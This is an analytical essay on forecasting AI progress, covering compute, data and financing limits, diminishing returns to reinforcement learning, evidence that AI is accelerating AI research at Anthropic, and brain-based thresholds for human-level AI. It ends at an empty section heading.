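In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown that has not arrived. It argued that each tenfold increase in a company's computation would add about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Investors would want to see the returns on each step before paying for the next. OpenAI's stock of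 computation was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that pace held, the company would have a cluster costing a trillion dollars by about 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to push that date back by roughly five years.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the yearly growth in spending on computation at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic in November 2026. Suppliers had shortened some lead times (xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days), and investors had committed money without waiting for each set of results.

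The two companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their use every year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold a year, they would use all of it by mid-2029. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply.

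In the earlier illustration, a fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth lengthens a four-month doubling time to 4.9 months, or to about six if algorithmic progress depends on computation. The timing of the slowdown may matter more than its size. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours about a year before the companies run out of room to expand. At seven months per doubling, the slowdown would begin before the horizon reached 2,000 hours.

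### Training data

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text and projected that this would grow by half by 2030. After adding images, video and audio, and adjusting for poor quality and repeated use, it estimated a total equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

Data needs grow only with the square root of computation, because developers use the rest of the increase to make the model larger. By the study's figures, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 6×10^28 FLOP. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP uses 3.3 times as much computation, so it needs 1.8 times as much data, or about 730 trillion tokens. There could be too little data for such a run if the low estimate is right, but there would be plenty if the high one is.

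That calculation applies to models that learn by imitating text. Developers have since moved much of their training to reinforcement learning, which avoids the shortage of text because the model generates its own material. But developers still need problems with checkable answers, which are harder to find outside programming and mathematics. If good problems run short, other abilities could stall even as benchmark scores keep rising.

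### Money

The hyperscalers, the large technology companies that own most AI data centres, used to pay for these centres out of their earnings. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by 23%. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that total spending overtook that cash in the second quarter. These companies remain very profitable, but they now have to borrow to keep building at this pace.

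In November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 total. The Bank put their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion and said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A week earlier, companies in the Nasdaq index had lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

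Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money won't be the immediate limit. Investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. The largest part, $34.5 billion, went to a separate company that buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running above $47 billion a year.

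The deal shows that lenders will finance AI computation on a huge scale, but it also illustrates the Bank's concern. Broadcom is guaranteeing a customer's payments for Broadcom's own products, which makes each loan safer but not the industry as a whole. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion just as its sales were falling, and lenders would be trying to resell used chips when few companies wanted them.

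Suppose spending on AI chips levels off after a year in which the total computing power of the world's stock tripled. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective every year, and few wear out, the total would still grow 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the year after and 1.5-fold in the third. This is close to the twofold case in the table above. Growth would stop altogether only if companies almost completely stopped buying chips.

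Continuing at the current pace is also hard. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have absorbed the existing supply of computing power, fourfold annual growth in their computation would require that spending to more than double every year. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that, some slowdown in computation around the end of the decade looks likely to me, though its timing depends more on investor sentiment than on technical limits that can be calculated. Tight regulation could also bring it forward. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists regulation, investor sentiment and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for growth to slow.

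### Diminishing returns to reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that additional computation would soon improve AI much less than it had. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows the effect of more reinforcement learning during training, and the other shows the effect of letting the finished model reason for longer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

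Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning computation it would take to match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of those jumps used about 100 times as much training computation as the previous model. Earlier estimates suggest that getting the same gain from longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning does, so it would take about a million times as much computation.

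The cost of scaling up reinforcement learning did not matter at first because developers spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by only 9%. By Ord's reading of a company chart, xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the rest of its training. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, developers would mostly have to improve results by letting models reason for longer, which would cost them more every time someone used the model.

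Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000 figure is based on little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord had to read slopes from a few points, though he found a similar slope in a later curve for o3. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

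A steeper slope greatly reduces the computation needed because it acts on the exponent. Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten, so Ord's millionfold increase in computation becomes a thousandfold increase. At fourfold growth a year, developers would need five years instead of ten. That is still slow for one GPT-sized jump, but it would not bring progress to a halt.

Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten every year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, though in eight months rather than a year.

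The 2026 results count against Ord's argument if it is read as a forecast that growth in the time horizon would soon slow. The horizon rose from a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours for the leading models a year later, nearly three doublings. The results don't refute his claim about reinforcement learning, because developers don't publish how much of their computation goes into it, and larger base models, better algorithms or longer reasoning could have produced the same gains. Ord had expected longer reasoning to take over, and the shortage of computing capacity in 2026 fits that expectation fairly well. His claim that developers may have lost the ability to turn computation into intelligence looks too strong, unless none of the gains from longer reasoning count as intelligence.

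### The argument that something is missing

Some researchers think that current methods lack something that no amount of computation will supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves, has no lasting memory, and can't plan by predicting the results of its actions. He wants to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict in abstract terms what will happen next, without predicting every detail.

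LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to doubt language models. They produce their answers one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an irrecoverable error at each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is correct, but its assumptions fit reasoning models badly. These models can go back and fix mistakes they notice, so most errors are recoverable. In the data Ord collected, accuracy rises when models reason for longer, whereas the formula implies that it should fall.

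François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. On this view, a model can score well on familiar kinds of task because its developers trained it on many of them, yet still be poor at anything truly new. Ord notes that OpenAI's reasoning models improved on the first ARC test much as they did on competition mathematics, by using more computation per problem. Someone who shares Chollet's view can fairly answer that solving problems with more computation doesn't show that a system learns efficiently. But for a trend forecast to hold, systems only have to complete the work at an affordable price, and the price of a given capability has been falling fast.

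The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a more practical version of the argument in 2025. He observed that people become valuable at work mostly by learning on the job. They learn from mistakes and corrections and gradually pick up their colleagues' preferences, whereas a language model starts each session with the same abilities. Developers can give it notes from earlier sessions or let it read a long project history, but Patel doubted that written notes could replace learning through practice. Others expect longer memories and frequent retraining to close most of the gap.

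Patel's argument seems to me the most serious of these for a forecast based on time horizons. METR times people on tasks that give them little chance to improve as they work. On a 2,000-hour task, that improvement could account for most of a person's advantage over an AI. If so, the horizon might grow quickly through tasks of a week or a month and then slow down, or it might keep growing because the benchmark still leaves out work where learning matters.

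Researchers can also look for a missing ingredient. Reasoning training was arguably one, but we can't infer from one success how long the next would take to find. Researchers could test Patel's claim by giving people and AI systems a series of related tasks from the same project and measuring how much faster each group gets.

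## Could AI that does AI research make the trend too slow?

AI developers increasingly use AI to do their research. If it helps them find better methods, they will build more capable systems sooner, and those systems will speed up research further. Forecasts from a trend line fitted to the years when people did nearly all the research would then date milestones too late.

### When the loop speeds up

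Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI gives a developer more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Any link can be weak. Extra labour adds little if researchers are already waiting for chips to test their ideas on, and extra effort adds little if they have used up the easy ideas.

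We can extend the equation for algorithmic progress to include labour:

growth rate of A ∝ L^0.55·X^0.45 / A^β

A is the gain from better algorithms, L is the combined research labour of people and AI, and X is the computation spent on experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The weights 0.55 and 0.45 come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who is unsure of them.

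Suppose β is 1. Each time A doubles, research effort (the top of the fraction) must also double to keep A growing at the same rate. With a fixed stock of chips, that takes 3.5 times as much labour, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Growth accelerates if doubling A lets AI supply more than 3.5 times as much labour, and slows if it supplies less. A developer that also doubles its experimental computation needs only twice the labour.

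Nobody has good measurements of β or of how much labour each improvement adds, and Davidson thinks the loop "could go either way". Even if it never accelerates by itself, he expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI can do all of the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,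 but they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of their case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

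Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training computation was not the cause. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. AI did this mostly by helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers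 told METR of "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR said it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover the reasons for the 80% figure, so relying on that figure means trusting METR's judgment. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR takes no payment for such work, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

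Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

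### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

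Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training computation. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (2/3)·2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they used to supply half, they must improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of it.

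Next she assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, and that AI has sped up only the labour. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months of faster progress the required uplift would be about 10x, though she calls the number very uncertain. A 10x uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would duplicate one another's work.

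The weight on labour matters at least as much as METR's measurement. If algorithms supplied two thirds of earlier progress, then with Redwood Research's preferred weight of 0.55, doubling the overall pace requires a 5.3x labour uplift, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. Greenblatt also finds weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of 3.7x and 21x respectively.

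The assumption that only labour sped up may also be wrong. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. A 2.5-fold increase in both labour and chips would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. METR's confidence about training computation doesn't address this argument, because the chips used for experiments are a separate quantity.

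Even if AI deserves the credit for past progress because it led Anthropic to buy the extra chips, a forecaster still needs to know whether the loop can keep going when the supply of chips grows slowly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates computation and how much of its research AI performs. A few years of these figures would help settle the disagreement.

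### How much faster are researchers working?

Cotra's 10x is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff informally report from their internal models, but this is weaker support than it looks because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade software developers to use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

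A follow-up found some evidence of a speed-up, but developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. METR thinks this made its figures too low and that developers had gained more by early 2026.

People can also mean different things by uplift. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. Someone with an AI assistant takes on small jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand, so the speed gain on those jobs exaggerates the benefit. METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave about 4x, but Greenblatt's best guess at the time was that AI sped up the company's employees by 1.55x.

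Another way to estimate uplift is to measure output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which it called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure would mean for research overall. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, their research output would rise with the square root of their code output, to 2.8 times its earlier level.

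AI may also write longer code for the same job. If it uses 1.8 times as many lines, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code and gets an uplift of around 2x, though his central estimate is 2.5x.

The cleanest measurement so far compares two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. That is a large gain for models released about four months apart, but it comes from a pilot with only one task, which a computer can easily score.

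Estimates from mid-2026 therefore mostly lie between 1.5x and 3x, well below what Cotra inferred for November. Uplift may have risen quickly over the summer and autumn, as the comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 suggests, or METR's estimate of a doubling may be too high. If the true figure is the 1.4x that METR found for all developers, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI raised the pace of progress by about 1.3x. With Redwood's weights, this requires a labour uplift of only about 2x, again before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate, and it seems at least as plausible as a tenfold uplift that few people noticed until November.

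### Turning uplift into dates

The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast from this kind of evidence. Its nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project first estimated when this would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

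Both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, the lower threshold makes the date about six months earlier.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method based on coding uplift, partly because they thought its threshold was much less uncertain. The simplest version extends uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. If u is today's uplift, U is the threshold and T is the doubling time of uplift minus one, then

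arrival time = T·log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2x for today's uplift, 20x for the threshold and five months for the doubling time. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The five-month doubling time came from a series of Anthropic staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The newest model in the series, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend, so the forecasters corrected for this and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the estimate to five months because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. Staff may well exaggerate their uplift, but the doubling time is still correct if they always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor.

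Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Time from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift in August of 1.04x, METR's lowest figure | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift in August of 4x, the staff survey's figure | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
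| Threshold of 32x, as in the project's full model | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, while disagreement about today's uplift shifts it by more than two and a half years. This is fairly hopeful, because better experiments can measure today's uplift.

When the forecasters combined this method with others and added their own judgment, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

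### The November revision

METR's assessment came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026 had been less than 4%.

They responded by moving to a later milestone and an earlier date. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

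| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained with each point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's 1.7x | February 2027 |

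The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and several use staff reports or METR's estimate directly.

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. The forecasters got it by running their old model many times and keeping the runs that matched METR's 1.7x. The model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, and in a typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The world may have followed one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case its rare paths are a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later.

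They looked for why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. Another possibility is that METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters had some evidence for their low expectations, and Greenblatt, using a similar model, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### Can the acceleration continue?

METR measured the acceleration over a single year, using a small number of models. dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). A single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fits the points well. Such a jump need not happen every year, but growth in this reading is still faster after it, and dprkay thinks the pace may recently have reached 2x after running at about 1.5x for much of 2026. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two named hiring among the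 biggest causes, and one favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Work that AI can't do could also slow the loop. If researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, any part that AI doesn't speed up limits the total uplift. For a 20x uplift, that part must have taken less than 5% of their working time before AI. Choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results could easily take more. Naam's figures suggest that, in OpenAI's own work, AI could complete only tasks of about 12 minutes at an 80% success rate, so people would still have a great deal of work to direct.

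The mix of tasks can change, though. Kwa points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. Unless most of the extra code is padding, researchers have found ways to replace some of their other work with quickly produced code, for example by running an experiment when they would once have argued about the result.

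Computing power for experiments is harder to replace. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, which imply that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may show their value only in training runs larger than anyone has tried, and faster researchers can't find those algorithms without more chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

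AI labour is also getting expensive. From a chart OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that spending on AI by its heaviest users among researchers doubled in five weeks in the summer of 2026, to about $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes hard to sustain. Cheaper models would help, but some of the growth in uplift may have come from a rise in spending that can't continue.

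Adding this feedback to the time-horizon trend can count the same acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models and already includes whatever help AI gave in building them. At that pace the horizon would go from 40 hours to 2,000 in 20 months, or in 13 months if the pace doubled every year from now on. The same yearly doubling would cut the time to reach 20,000 hours from 32 months to 18, so the feedback matters more for distant milestones. If the recent gains faded and the doubling time went back to seven months, reaching 2,000 hours would take about 40 months. Losing the current acceleration would therefore change that date by more than twice as much as a yearly doubling of the pace would.

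## How hard is human intelligence to match, and can a trend line be drawn to it?

The worked example used 2,000 hours, a working year, as the threshold for AI that can do all of a software engineer's work. Nobody knows whether that figure is even close to right. Before anyone could measure time horizons, forecasters usually took their threshold from the brain, the one system known to produce human intelligence. They estimated how much computation a brain does and asked when computers would do as much.

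### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, because researchers understood its circuits better than those of the rest of the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch. Matching the retina would therefore take

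1,000,000 · 100 · 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second by scaling up an estimate for the retina, which is about 100,000 times smaller. Extrapolating the trend in computing, he expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. He thought hardware would set the date because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster computers.

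Ten years earlier, Moravec had estimated 10^13 operations per second. As he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had used the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which accounts for the tenfold difference between the estimates. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a later date, predicting that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050 on computers of 10^14 instructions per second.

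In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2×10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level in 2023. By 2005 he was predicting that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century, or by about 2030.

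The most careful estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method adds up the signals passing between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

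He gave no date for human-level AI, because his figures assume that somebody has already written the right software. Any forecast based on them now depends almost entirely on that assumption. One H100 chip does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for AI, so reaching Carlsmith's 10^21 would take about a million of them. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million by the end of 2025. On almost any of these estimates, the world's computers have had enough raw speed for some time. A forecaster who used speed alone as the threshold would have to conclude that human-level AI is overdue.

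### Copying a brain in detail

The threshold is much higher for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating it closely enough that the simulation behaves as the original would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Simulating which neurons fire and when would take about 10^18 operations per second. Adding the electrical behaviour within each neuron would take about 10^22, and adding its chemistry about 10^25. Sandberg and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach these levels in about 2019, 2033 and 2044.

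The first supercomputer to perform 10^18 operations per second started up in 2022, close to schedule, but nobody had an emulation of a human brain to run on it. A follow-up, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divides the work into recording the activity of living neurons, mapping their connections, and building models from the results. Faster chips help mainly with building the models. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, yet in 2025 no simulation reproduced everything the worm does.

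The emulation figures don't help much in predicting when AI could do a software engineer's job, because an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, including whatever in it is accidental or wasteful. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepts that a faithful copy might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, but finds it very implausible that intelligence in general needs that much detail. The figures are useful to a forecaster mainly for avoiding a confusion. Someone who quotes 10^25 as "the brain's computing power" is giving an estimate of what it takes to copy a brain, which may differ from what it takes to match its intelligence.

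### How far a wrong threshold moves the date

Suppose the true threshold lies somewhere between one value and another R times as high. Getting from the lower to the higher takes log2(R) doublings, and each doubling takes T, so

spread in the date = T·log2(R)

As with the choice between one working year and ten, the starting point drops out. The spread depends only on how uncertain the threshold is and how fast the measure grows:

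| Disagreement about the threshold | Factor R | Doubling every two years | Every seven months | Every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's two estimates | 10 | 6.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 | 2,000 | 22 years | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Ends of Carlsmith's synapse estimate | 10,000 | 27 years | 7.8 years | 4.4 years |
| Emulating firing alone or chemistry too | 10 million | 47 years | 14 years | 7.8 years |

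People have learned rather little about the brain's computing needs since Carlsmith wrote, but this uncertainty now matters less to the forecast date because the quantities that forecasters extrapolate grow much faster. When computing power doubled every two years, a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about those needs meant an uncertainty of about 27 years in the date. If the extrapolated quantity doubles every four months, the same uncertainty spans a little over four years.

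### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her threshold on the computation needed for training, because an AI model has to be trained, much as a brain has to develop and learn before it is useful.

Her "biological anchors" were several guesses at that amount. One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Others were the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain, if each lesson took seconds, hours or years. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra spread 90% of her confidence across the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all were far too low.

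She then projected effective compute forward until it reached each anchor. The combined results gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The middle of her range was about a trillion times GPT-3's training computation.

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked too late to most people who work on such forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the problem to the slope of the trend line. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Her main source for that number was one paper on image recognition, which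 found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that for transformative AI, and acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part.

A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. At the slower pace, the threshold would have to be some 300,000 times lower to be reached ten years sooner. That is why criticism of the stranger anchors, such as the one based on evolution, had so little effect on the answer. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's dates.

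A full rerun of the model gives a similar result. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's help with research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because 2030 is close to what forecasters now expect. This agreement gives the approach some support, but those forecasters have seen the same growth in computation, and transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the factor of a trillion remains untested.

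The threshold also matters more, relative to the slope, as a milestone gets closer. An error in the slope accumulates over every remaining doubling, while an error in the threshold changes the number of doublings by the same amount at any distance. Cotra had about 40 doublings to go. The time horizon needs only 5.6 more to reach 2,000 hours, so the choice between a doubling time of seven months and one of 3.6 months moves that date by about 19 months. At the faster pace, raising the threshold a hundredfold moves it by 24 months. Forecasters in late 2026 therefore have more reason to worry about the threshold than Cotra did.

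### Do brains and machines use computation in the same way?

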